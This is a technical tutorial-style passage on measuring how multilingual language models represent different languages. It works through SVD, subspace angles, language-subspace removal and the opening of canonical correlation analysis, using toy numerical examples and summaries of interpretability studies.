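# Comparing activations across languages with SVD, CCA and PARAFAC2

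## Activations, parallel text and the question of a shared space

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes text in many languages. For each sentence it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which differ between a sentence and its translation. Researchers compare these activations to find out how far the model handles different languages in the same way. Three common methods for this come from statistics and linear algebra. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table of numbers into directions of variation, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds combinations of two sets of variables that rise and fall together, and PARAFAC2 factorises several tables at once. All three need a matched table for each language, and how researchers prepare those tables limits what they can conclude from any later score.

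### From sentences to an activation matrix

Much of the early work used multilingual BERT (mBERT), a network that Google trained to predict hidden words in Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that its input has no language marker and that nothing in its training explicitly rewards similar activations for a sentence and its translation.

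A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from one vocabulary that all the languages share. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens in the sentence. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its activation, and each position in the vector is a neuron. mBERT has 12 layers of 768 neurons, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 16 layers of 2,048 neurons.

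*Multilingual and Multi-Domain Representational Patterns Across Transformer-Based Models* (Del, 2024) distinguishes masked models such as mBERT, where an activation depends on the tokens to its left and right, from causal models, where it depends only on its own token and those before it. Llama is a causal model. Many translation systems have two parts, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation.

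To compare two languages, a researcher runs n sentences through the model and records one activation vector per sentence at one layer. These vectors form the rows of an n-by-p activation matrix, with one column per neuron. The translations, kept in the same order, give a second n-by-p matrix. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) built 15,000-by-768 matrices for each of 28 languages at every layer of mBERT.

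Every method in this field uses a few statistics of the columns. Suppose one neuron takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three English sentences, and 2, 6 and 4 on their German translations. The means are 2 and 4, so the deviations are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 2, 0). Variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1, which gives 2/2 = 1 for English and 8/2 = 4 for German. Covariance is the sum of the products of paired deviations, also divided by n − 1, which gives (2 + 0 + 0)/2 = 1. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square roots of both variances, which gives 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Doubling all the German values would double the covariance and leave the correlation at 0.5.

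### The interlingua question

In machine translation, an interlingua is a common intermediate form between the source and target languages. Interest in the idea revived when a neural network translated between languages that were never paired in its training data. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, which then translated Portuguese directly into Spanish. It scored 21.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Adding the reverse directions to the training raised the score to 24.8, while a network trained on Portuguese–Spanish text scored 31.5. For Spanish to Japanese, direct translation scored 9.1 and translation through English scored 18.0.

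The Google team also plotted the network's internal vectors for 74 phrases in English, Japanese and Korean, and found that they clustered by meaning across the three languages. But for Portuguese and Spanish, many of the vectors for the translation direction the network hadn't been trained on lay in a separate region, and the translations from that region tended to be worse.

mBERT sharpened the question, because it had no translation task to learn from. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, a researcher trains a model on a task in one language and uses it for that task in another without further training. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and it then labelled Hindi, in the Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. From English it reached 87% on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested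 transfer on five tasks covering 39 languages and found mBERT competitive with the best published methods. A classifier fitted to Urdu activations can only work on Hindi ones if the two have something in common. It does not follow that they have everything in common, since labelling parts of speech may draw on a small fraction of what an activation holds.

Researchers still disagree about how much is shared. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that language models translate by converting the source sentence into language-neutral features and generating the target sentence from them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one number per source language and one per target language accounted for 93% of the variance in BLEU between language pairs, leaving little for pair-specific mechanisms to explain. Martins and Dunn (2026) found in *Where Are Language-Specific Features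 Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that language identity remains easy to recover at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The two findings are compatible because an activation can encode both shared content and language identity.

A model also does not seem to need translations to develop shared structure. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. By the end of training, the degree of sharing was about the same in all four models on most measures.

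### Four claims that "similar" can make

Saying that two languages have similar activations can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

*Linear readout* is the claim that a weighted sum of neurons can recover the same information from both matrices, with the weights fitted separately for each language. *Matching distances* is the claim that sentences close together in one language have translations close together in the other. *Matching neurons* is the claim that a given neuron carries the same content in both languages. *Matching use* is the claim that later layers use that content in the same way in both languages.

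A toy model with two neurons shows how these can differ. Four sentences differ in topic (weather or sport) and form (question or statement), and the table gives their activations in three imaginary languages.

| Sentence | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, question | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Weather, statement | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Sport, question | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−10, 1) |
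| Sport, statement | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) |

In language B the two neurons have swapped roles. The distances between sentences are the same as in A, and a readout fitted to B recovers the topic perfectly from the second neuron. But the rule that works for A, "a positive first neuron means weather", is right for only two of the four sentences in B, no better than guessing. The correlation between the first neurons in A and B is zero.

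In language C, each neuron has the same role as in A, but the topic neuron's values are spread ten times as far apart. Each neuron still correlates perfectly with its counterpart in A, and A's rule for the topic works on all four sentences. The distances differ, however. The weather question is 2 units from the weather statement and 20 from the sport question, whereas in A both distances are 2. So matching neurons and matching distances do not imply each other. Either one, if exact, guarantees linear readout, so linear readout is the weakest of the three claims about the numbers.

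The table cannot show whether later layers use the topic in the same way for A and B. They might use it when processing A but not B, and the activations would look the same.

Trained networks can also have similar distances in two languages without shared coordinates. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained small models on pairs of artificial languages whose grammars shared their upper, more abstract rules but differed in their lower rules and vocabulary. They used a looser test than matching distances, checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one language were also near it in the other. The neighbours matched in the middle layers, even in models that had never seen the two languages mixed. Yet without mixed-language sentences, a linear classifier trained on one language did not transfer well to the other, however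 much data the model was trained on. With mixing, the amount of training data the model needed for the classifier to transfer was roughly inversely proportional to the mixing rate.

Doshi and colleagues use "alignment" only for this stronger property, shared coordinates, and argue that zero-shot transfer depends on it. Del makes a related argument for matching neurons, saying that a classifier trained on English keeps working in the other language only if the neurons it relies on behave alike in both. That seems right for those neurons, but transfer on one task needs only the classifier's weighted sum to carry over, so the other neurons could differ freely.

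"Alignment" has other definitions too. In *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) distinguish how close vectors are from whether a classifier transfers between languages. Closeness is weak if a sentence is nearer to its translation than to any other sentence in the target language, and strong if it is also nearer to its translation than to other sentences in its own language. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) defines "weak" and "strong" differently. Strong alignment requires a fixed margin between equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, and weak alignment requires similarity to rise with relatedness of meaning. All of these definitions compare positions in a common space or reuse one classifier across it, so they are closer to matching neurons than to the other claims, and Language B would fail them.

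Testing whether a model uses its activations in the same way across languages requires evidence from its computations. Brinton and colleagues swapped the internal values of individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and found that the heads most influential in translation also affected grammatical choices within a single language. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports partly shared mechanisms for subject–verb agreement across 29 languages and five model families, though the degree of sharing varies between languages.

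### Matching the rows

The comparison needs parallel sentences, which are translations of one another. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Leino and Tiedemann used several collections, including the 997 development sentences of FLORES+, a translation benchmark. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) assembled nearly 3,000 sentences that exist in all 103 languages of the translation model they studied in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*. With such a set, researchers can compare every pair of languages on the same content. The number of sentences needed depends on the number of neurons and on the index, as discussed in the later section on chance.

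In parallel text, sentences line up across languages but tokens do not. The English "I am hungry" has three words and the Spanish "Tengo hambre" has two, and their second words, "am" and "hambre" ("hunger"), do not correspond. Word order also differs between languages, and a tokenizer may keep a word whole in English but split its Finnish equivalent into four pieces. Kudugunta and colleagues considered a version of CCA for unaligned data, but it requires estimates of how likely each pair of tokens is to match, which they judged infeasible to obtain for a multilingual study.

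Mean pooling replaces the token activations of a sentence with their average. Kudugunta and colleagues note that comparing a sentence with its translation this way amounts to assuming that each token in one is equally likely to correspond to every token in the other. If a sentence has token activations a₁, …, aₘ and its translation has b₁, …, bₖ, then the difference between the two averages equals the average of aᵢ − bⱼ over all m × k pairs of tokens, so wrong pairs count as much as right ones. Researchers usually leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring sentences to equal length, and Pires and colleagues also left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of mBERT's input.

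CLS pooling keeps only the activation of a special token that mBERT's input format places before the sentence. During training, mBERT used this token at its last layer to predict whether one sentence followed another, and Singh and colleagues took the token as a summary of the input. Training gives the token no such direct role at lower layers. In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) used CLS activations to search for each English sentence's translation and almost never found it in layers 0 to 4. The choice of pooling also helped reverse a published conclusion about mBERT.

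In a causal model, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, so the last token is the natural choice when a single token must represent the sentence. However, that token is often a full stop, and its activation is also used to predict what comes next, so it may hold less information about the sentence than about the likely continuation. Mean pooling remains common for causal models. Leino and Tiedemann used it, as did Martins and Dunn, although the average includes activations of early tokens, which cannot depend on most of the sentence.

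Researchers can also use words as rows. They get the word pairs from a bilingual dictionary or from software that matches words within parallel sentences. When the tokenizer splits a word, they keep one piece or average the pieces. Using words avoids compressing a whole sentence into one vector and produces many more rows from the same text, but the rows are less independent because words from one sentence share a context. Frequent words can also dominate the sample, and word-matching errors put unrelated content in the same row.

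### Centring

Before computing an index, researchers normally centre each matrix by subtracting each column's mean. For example, one neuron might have the values (1, 2, 3) for three sentences in English and (11, 12, 13) for the same sentences in French. Every French value is 10 higher, so a single value is enough to identify the language. Subtracting the means, 2 and 12, leaves (−1, 0, 1) in both languages, with a correlation of 1.

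Adding any constant c to every value in a column raises its mean by c and leaves the deviations unchanged, so an index computed from the deviations is invariant to this offset. Two languages can therefore score 1 after centring even if they occupy entirely separate regions of the space.

*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) reports that the identity of a language is approximately a constant shift in mBERT's activations. Pires and colleagues had already used this idea to find translations. They took 5,000 English–German sentence pairs, computed the average difference between the two languages' vectors, added it to each English vector and looked for the nearest German one. At all but the bottom layers, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time.

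Martins and Dunn kept the offset between languages, computed the mean activation of each language and checked which mean each sentence was nearest to. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 98% or 99% of sentences were nearest to the mean of their own language. This test would have been impossible if they had centred each language separately, because all three means would have been zero. Their result is compatible with a high score from a centred index, because the two measure different parts of the activations.

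Centring can discard information that the model uses. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) tested this kind of information in XLM-R, a masked model trained on 100 languages, by shifting activations from one language's mean to another's and confining them to the directions in which the target language varies most. The share of predicted tokens that belonged to the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. Shifting the mean alone also raised this share substantially. Removing the difference between language means is reasonable when testing whether content is shared, but a full account of how the model treats language has to include that difference.

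### Confounds in parallel data

Two matrices can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with shared meaning.

Translated text is one source of bias in these comparisons. It tends to be simpler and more explicit than text written directly in a language, and it often follows the wording of the original, a tendency that machine translation can strengthen. Singh and colleagues produced the data for 14 of their 28 languages with Google Translate. In an illustration in their paper, the English phrase "one of our number", meaning a member of the group, becomes a phrase about numerals in both German and French. Such literal translation can make two sentences more alike in form but less alike in meaning, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

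Names, numbers and web addresses often stay the same in translation. Leino and Tiedemann found that even an untrained model with random weights gave translation pairs a clearly higher average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) than random English–Finnish pairs. An untrained model cannot be matching meanings, and they suggest that the gap may come from tokens the two sentences share, such as names. Pires and colleagues suspect that such tokens also help a model develop a shared space during training. If so, the tokens that complicate the measurement also partly explain why the shared space exists.

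Related languages also share pieces of ordinary words, called subwords. Singh and colleagues counted the subwords that languages share and grouped the languages by that count alone. The resulting family tree almost exactly matched the one they obtained from mBERT's early layers, so the tree from those layers may reflect little more than spelling, even if it looks like linguistic knowledge. Overlap does not explain all of mBERT's transfer between languages, however, because in experiments by Pires and colleagues it scored between 40% and 70% at recognising names even for pairs of languages with almost no subwords in common.

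Sentence length is a confound that is easier to overlook. Long sentences usually have long translations, and Chang and colleagues found directions in XLM-R that encode a token's position in much the same way across languages. A neuron that encoded only position, with value 1 at the first token, 2 at the second and so on, would have a mean-pooled value of 5.5 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 20.5 for one of 40. If the translations had 12 and 44 tokens, the values would be 6.5 and 22.5. Over many sentences, this neuron would correlate strongly between the two languages without encoding any of their content. One check is to pair each sentence with an unrelated sentence as long as its translation and see how much of the score remains.

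## Singular value decomposition and the directions each language uses

The variation that remains after centring is usually spread over many neurons, so comparing neurons one at a time can miss it. SVD finds the combinations of neurons along which a language's activations vary most. Researchers can then check whether another language's activations vary along the same combinations.

### The three factors

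SVD writes a centred n-by-p activation matrix X as a product of three matrices:

X = USVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of neurons, made up of p weights, one per neuron, whose squares add up to 1. Any two directions are perpendicular. S is a diagonal matrix with one non-negative number per direction, the singular value, in descending order. Each column of U has one number per sentence, which gives the sentence's position along the matching direction on a standardised scale. Multiplying by the singular value restores the original scale, so US contains the sentences' coordinates along these directions.

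Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions. It starts from the covariance matrix, a p-by-p table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. For a centred X, this matrix is XᵀX/(n − 1). Substituting USVᵀ for X gives VS²Vᵀ/(n − 1), because UᵀU is the identity matrix. The columns of V are therefore the principal directions, and the variance along direction i is sᵢ²/(n − 1). Direction i's share of the total variance is sᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values.

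### A two-neuron example

This example uses the same four sentences about weather and sport in a fourth imaginary language, D. The activations are already centred, and the last two columns give each sentence's coordinates along the SVD directions.

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, question | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Weather, statement | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
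| Sport, question | −1 | −3 | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| Sport, statement | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

XᵀX has 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 in both diagonal positions and 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 in the other two. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (32, 32), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (8, −8). The matrix only scales these two vectors, by 32 and 8, so they point in the directions that SVD finds. Dividing each by √2 gives it length 1. The singular values are the square roots of the scale factors, √32 ≈ 5.66 and √8 ≈ 2.83. The first direction explains 32/40 = 80% of the variance and the second explains 20%.

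Direction 1 is the sum of the two neurons and separates weather from sport. Direction 2 is their difference and separates questions from statements. If a researcher keeps only the first direction, both weather sentences become (2, 2) and both sport sentences become (−2, −2). This keeps 80% of the variance but loses the distinction between questions and statements.

SVD matched the two meaningful features here because they were uncorrelated and differed in variance. In language A from the earlier table, both directions have the same variance, so SVD could return any perpendicular pair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that features in real networks often correlate or overlap, while PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular.

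### Comparing two subspaces

To compare two languages, a researcher keeps the top k columns of V for each, written V_A and V_B. Each set of columns spans a subspace, which is a line if k is 1 and a plane if k is 2. Principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to k. The singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of these angles. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) uses this method to compare separately fine-tuned translation models. The models used largely the same neurons, but their main directions in the upper layers diverged.

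A second method projects language B's centred activations, X_B, onto A's subspace and measures the fraction of B's variance that remains. This fraction is the sum of the squared entries of X_B V_A divided by the sum of the squared entries of X_B. Unlike principal angles, which weight all k directions equally, it gives more weight to the directions in which B's activations vary most.

Language C, from the earlier table, has 400/404 = 99% of its variance along its first neuron, so its top direction is (1, 0), which is 45° from D's. C's top direction retains 20/40 = 50% of D's variance, while D's own retains 80%. The 50% is no better than chance, because a random k-dimensional subspace of p neurons retains k/p of the variance on average, which is half for one direction and two neurons. For this reason, *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) adjusts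 for random overlap when it compares subspaces by their principal angles.

Neither method needs parallel sentences, since V describes neurons and does not depend on the order of the rows. This also limits what the methods can show. Languages A and B have identical covariance matrices, so both methods would rate them as identical, even though the first neuron encodes topic in A and form in B. Two languages could even share a covariance matrix while encoding unrelated content. A match between subspaces alone therefore does not establish any of the four claims about similarity in the previous section.

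Defining the subspace by a task is one way to bring content back in. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) looked for the directions in mBERT that encode sentence structure. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Chi and colleagues fitted a linear map for each of 11 languages so that squared distances between the mapped activations matched distances in the tree. Maps with more than about 64 or 128 dimensions did no better, so the grammatical subspace is a small part of mBERT's 768 dimensions.

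The average principal angle between two languages' grammatical subspaces ranged from 54° for French and Spanish to 62° for Czech and Chinese. These angles are large, so the subspaces overlap only partly. Chi and colleagues also ranked source languages by how well each one's map worked on a given target language. This ranking agreed closely with the ranking by angle, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 or 0.82 depending on how they scored the trees.

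### How many directions to keep

The most common rule is to keep the smallest k that reaches a chosen share of the variance. In language D, a 75% threshold keeps one direction and a 90% threshold keeps both. Sometimes k is itself the result of interest. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) counts the directions needed to explain 95% of each language's variance in LLaMA3-8B. The count was relatively low in the first and last few layers, especially for Japanese and Korean.

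Effective rank doesn't require choosing a threshold. In *The Secret is in the Spectra*, Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) divide each singular value by the sum of all the singular values and compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, which measures how evenly they are spread. The effective rank is e raised to the power of this entropy. For language D, the proportions are 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is 0.64 and the effective rank is 1.9, which they would round down to 1. Two equal singular values would give an effective rank of exactly 2.

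Researchers can also choose k by performance on a task. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) takes sentence vectors made with LLaMA-2-7B, removes directions that vary with language, and scores the result on an English benchmark. Scores rose until about 14 directions had been removed, then gradually declined. This k suits the task but does not measure how many directions encode language.

### Subspaces for 88 languages in XLM-R

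Chang and colleagues did the most detailed study of this kind, using XLM-R. They used ordinary web text instead of translations, and each row of their data represented a token instead of a sentence. They collected about 262,000 activations for most of their 88 languages. For each language and layer, they kept enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, and thresholds from 75% to 99% gave similar results. The subspaces spanned by these directions had a median of 335 dimensions out of 768.

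They first tested whether these subspaces contain what the model needs. For an activation x, a language with directions V and a chosen centre μ, the projection is

x → VVᵀ(x − μ) + μ

which keeps the variation inside the subspace and replaces everything outside it with the value at the centre. They replaced the activations at one layer with their projections, let the model finish, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the hidden tokens.

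Projecting a language's activations onto that language's own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, even though it removed more than half of the dimensions. Projecting them onto another language's subspace, centred on that other language's mean, raised perplexity substantially. When Chang and colleagues used the other language's directions but kept the original language's mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. Most of the increase therefore came from shifting the mean, particularly in the deeper layers. This test is stronger than a comparison of angles because it measures an effect on the model's output. But a random subspace of 335 dimensions would retain 44% of the variance on average, so some agreement between languages would be expected by chance.

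They also measured the distance between the languages' covariance matrices, K_A and K_B:

distance = √(Σ log² λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. Each λ is the ratio of B's variance to A's along one direction. For the imaginary languages A and C the ratios are 100 and 1, so the distance is log 100 ≈ 4.6, and for A and B it is zero. To make the distances in XLM-R easier to interpret, Chang and colleagues worked out how far they would have to rotate or stretch a language's subspace to move it equally far from itself. The distance between Spanish and Chinese at layer 8 was equivalent to a rotation of 2° or a scaling by 1.53 along every axis. On average across languages, the figures for layers 6 to 11 were below 5° and below 1.6.

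A two-degree rotation sounds much smaller than scaling activations by 1.53, which multiplies their variance by 2.3, but the two are the same distance under this measure. A small rotation counts for a lot because it moves some variation from the strongest directions into directions that had almost none, where the ratio of variances changes sharply. The subspaces are similar, but "within two degrees" overstates how similar.

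The means and subspaces also affect which language the model predicts. Combining the shift with the projection made XLM-R predict more tokens from the target language's vocabulary and cut the share from the original language's vocabulary from 75% to 21%. Projection onto the target's subspace alone worked about as well as the shift alone. A likely reason is that projection fixes activations at the target's mean along directions that vary in the original language but hardly at all in the target. These figures measure only which vocabulary the predicted tokens belong to, not whether the predictions still made sense.

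Chang and colleagues then used linear discriminant analysis to find language-sensitive axes, along which an activation's position indicates its language, and language-neutral axes, along which it does not. This method finds directions that separate labelled groups widely compared with the spread inside each group. With languages as the labels, the activations clustered loosely by language family. Activations from layers 5 to 9 were arranged in nearly the same way along the axes computed at layer 8, so the model seems to leave this information largely unchanged while it processes the sentence.

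With parts of speech as the labels, nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate clusters regardless of language. This result is more informative than the language-neutral encoding of token position, because XLM-R receives positions in the same form for every language but has to learn to align nouns with nouns. The evidence for neutrality is visual, from plots of the projected activations. The study also covers only one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, which may make the subspaces look more alike than they would in a more varied sample.

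### Comparing singular values alone

Sometimes the directions cannot be compared. Dubossarsky and colleagues worked with fastText word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word and which came from separate training runs for each language. The first of the 300 dimensions for Finnish has no relation to the first for English, so an angle between their subspaces would mean nothing. The list of singular values, or spectrum, is still comparable. Their singular value gap is

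SVG = Σ (log sᵢᴬ − log sᵢᴮ)²

The imaginary languages A and C have singular values (2, 2) and (20, 2), which gives a gap of 5.3. A second measure uses the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest one counted as significant.

Larger gaps were associated with worse results on cross-lingual tasks. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.79 across 930 language pairs for parsers trained on one language and tested on another. It was 0.52 for part-of-speech tagging, level with the best existing measure, and ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 for dictionary-style word translation, depending on the dataset and method. For machine translation into English it was 0.56, while a simple count of grammatical differences had a stronger correlation, at 0.66.

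The spectrum contains even less information about content than the subspace does, because rotating all the activations, swapping neurons or shuffling the sentences leaves every singular value unchanged. In a multilingual model all languages use the same neurons, so comparing only the spectra discards information that principal angles would use. The amount and quality of training text also affect word vectors, as Dubossarsky and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the correlation may exist because well-resourced languages have both similar spectra and better results.

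### Finding and removing a language subspace

The methods so far describe how each language varies around its mean. SVD can also be applied to the means themselves. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors of 10,000 sentences in each language, subtracted a component common to all the averages and ran SVD on the remainder. This gives at most L − 1 directions for L languages, so two languages give a single direction, along the line joining their means. Xie, Zhao and colleagues then removed each sentence vector's component in the subspace spanned by these directions. A vector e becomes e − MMᵀe, where the columns of M are the directions.

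They tested the method by searching for translations of sentences in 36 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Treatment | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 57.7 |
| Centring each language | 39.6 | 61.1 |
| Removing each language's own top 15 directions | 41.2 | 62.8 |
| Removing the joint language subspace | 44.6 | 65.1 |

Removing the subspace, unlike centring, deletes the differences between individual sentences along those directions, which helped here. Xie and colleagues found that the subspace encodes a good deal of syntax, so the name "language subspace" is slightly misleading. None of the treatments made much difference on LaBSE, a model whose training had already aligned translations.

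Removing the subspace lost nearly all its advantage over centring in a harder search, where the candidate answers came from 11 languages mixed together. For a version of mBERT fine-tuned on questions and answers in all 11, centring raised the score from 23.4 to 44.7, and removing the subspace raised it to 45.9. Constant offsets probably do more harm in a mixed pool because they favour candidates in particular languages.

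Researchers have since applied the same idea to large causal models. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing a language subspace moves the activations of other languages towards the English cluster, most clearly in the middle layers. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) subtracts the average of all the language means from each language's mean and uses the difference to steer a model's output towards that language. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), directions from PCA reliably switched the output language in seven models, although strong edits in late layers often produced degenerate text.

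A direction can control the output language without containing everything the model encodes about language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each problem they took the difference v between its activations in two languages and computed how much of it a subspace with directions U captures:

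captured share = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The share was lowest in the middle layers, where ten directions built from the language means captured 24% to 45% of the difference on a set of grade-school problems, depending on the model. Ten directions built from differences within each problem captured 30% to 46%, so more than half of the change that translation causes lay outside either subspace. In two of the models, ten ordinary PCA directions, computed without language labels, captured slightly more than the directions from the means. The share can therefore be high simply because both sets of directions follow the model's strongest variation.

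Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspaces completely and trained a new classifier on what was left, which still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Language identity must therefore be encoded redundantly, over many more directions than these methods find. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit that most improved accuracy on the problems raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but also cut the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8% to 80.6%. As a result, fewer answers were both correct and in the right language.

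### Variance and importance

All of these methods rank directions by variance, on the assumption that activations vary most along the directions that matter most. A direction's effect on the output also depends on how much weight later layers give it, which SVD does not measure. For example, a variation of 10 units along a direction with a weight of zero has no effect on the output, while a variation of 0.1 along a direction with a weight of 100 changes the output by 10.

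A neuron with very large values can make the ranking misleading. Suppose language D has a third neuron, with the values 100, −100, −100 and 100 on the four sentences. It is uncorrelated with the other two and accounts for 40,000 of the total sum of squares of 40,040, or 99.9%. A researcher who keeps just enough directions to account for 99% of the variance would keep this neuron and discard both topic and form.

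Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 causal models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM models, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at some layers. A classifier that used only those two directions identified the language no better than chance, while one that used the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Keeping only enough directions to reach 98% of the variance therefore removes almost all the information that identifies the language at these layers.

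Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested whether such a neuron matters to the output. They computed a negation direction for each of four languages by subtracting the average activation of affirmative sentences from that of matching negated ones. In Gemma-3-4B, a single neuron made up 86% to 93% of the squared length of these directions. Setting it to zero reduced the average cosine similarity between languages from 0.96 to 0.64, so the neuron accounted for much of the apparent similarity. Adding or subtracting the direction during translation made the model insert or drop a negation, and the success rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points on average without the neuron.

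*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that large neurons of this kind respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in most layers, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. If such neurons dominate a similarity index, it may reflect punctuation and position more than content.

One remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before SVD. In the three-neuron example, topic then accounts for 53% of the variance, the large neuron for 33% and form for 13%. But neurons that barely vary, and may contain only noise, then count as much as any other.

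The opposite error is to dismiss a direction that explains little variance but strongly affects the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no trace of the complex one, although half of the network's task depended on the complex feature. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early explain more of the variance. This network is not a language model, but the paper reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network used in all the language models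 discussed here.

Weak directions are not always important. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for a direction that encodes a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. Ordinary regression gives each principal direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so even a chance covariance produces a large weight where the variance is tiny. The resulting direction predicted birth years well on the data used to fit it. But when they replaced one person's value along it with another's, the model's answer hardly changed, and the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found a direction with far more variance, and replacing values along that direction cut the error to 7.1.

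Discarding low-variance directions, as SVCCA does in its first step, removes a lot of noise but may also remove a weak signal that the model uses.

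## Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA step by step

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. Unlike the subspace comparisons in the previous section, CCA uses the pairing of each sentence with its translation. It finds a weighted sum of neuron activations in each language so that the two sums rise and fall together across the sentence pairs. Machine learning researchers later developed two versions for neural networks, SVCCA and PWCCA.

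### From covariances to canonical correlations

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two languages, with matched rows. Choose a list of weights a for the neurons of X and a list b for the neurons of Y. Xa and Yb then have one value per sentence, and their correlation is

corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀC_XY b / √(aᵀC_X a × bᵀC_Y b)

C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the two languages' activations. The cross-covariance matrix C_XY, equal to XᵀY/(n − 1), contains the covariance of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. CCA finds the weights for the neurons in X and Y that maximize the correlation between the two weighted sums.

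The example for this section has two neurons per language.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in language X | 4 | 1 |
| Variance in language Y | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance between X and Y | 1.6 | 0.3 |

All other covariances are zero, so the covariance matrices are C_X = diag(4, 1), C_Y = diag(1, 1) and C_XY = diag(1.6, 0.3), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

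CCA maximizes correlation because covariance, though simpler to maximize, depends on scale. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a million would probably pull the direction of largest covariance towards that coordinate. In the example, multiplying neuron 2 of X by 10 would raise its covariance with Y from 0.3 to 3, above the 1.6 for neuron 1, although the two languages would be no more closely related.

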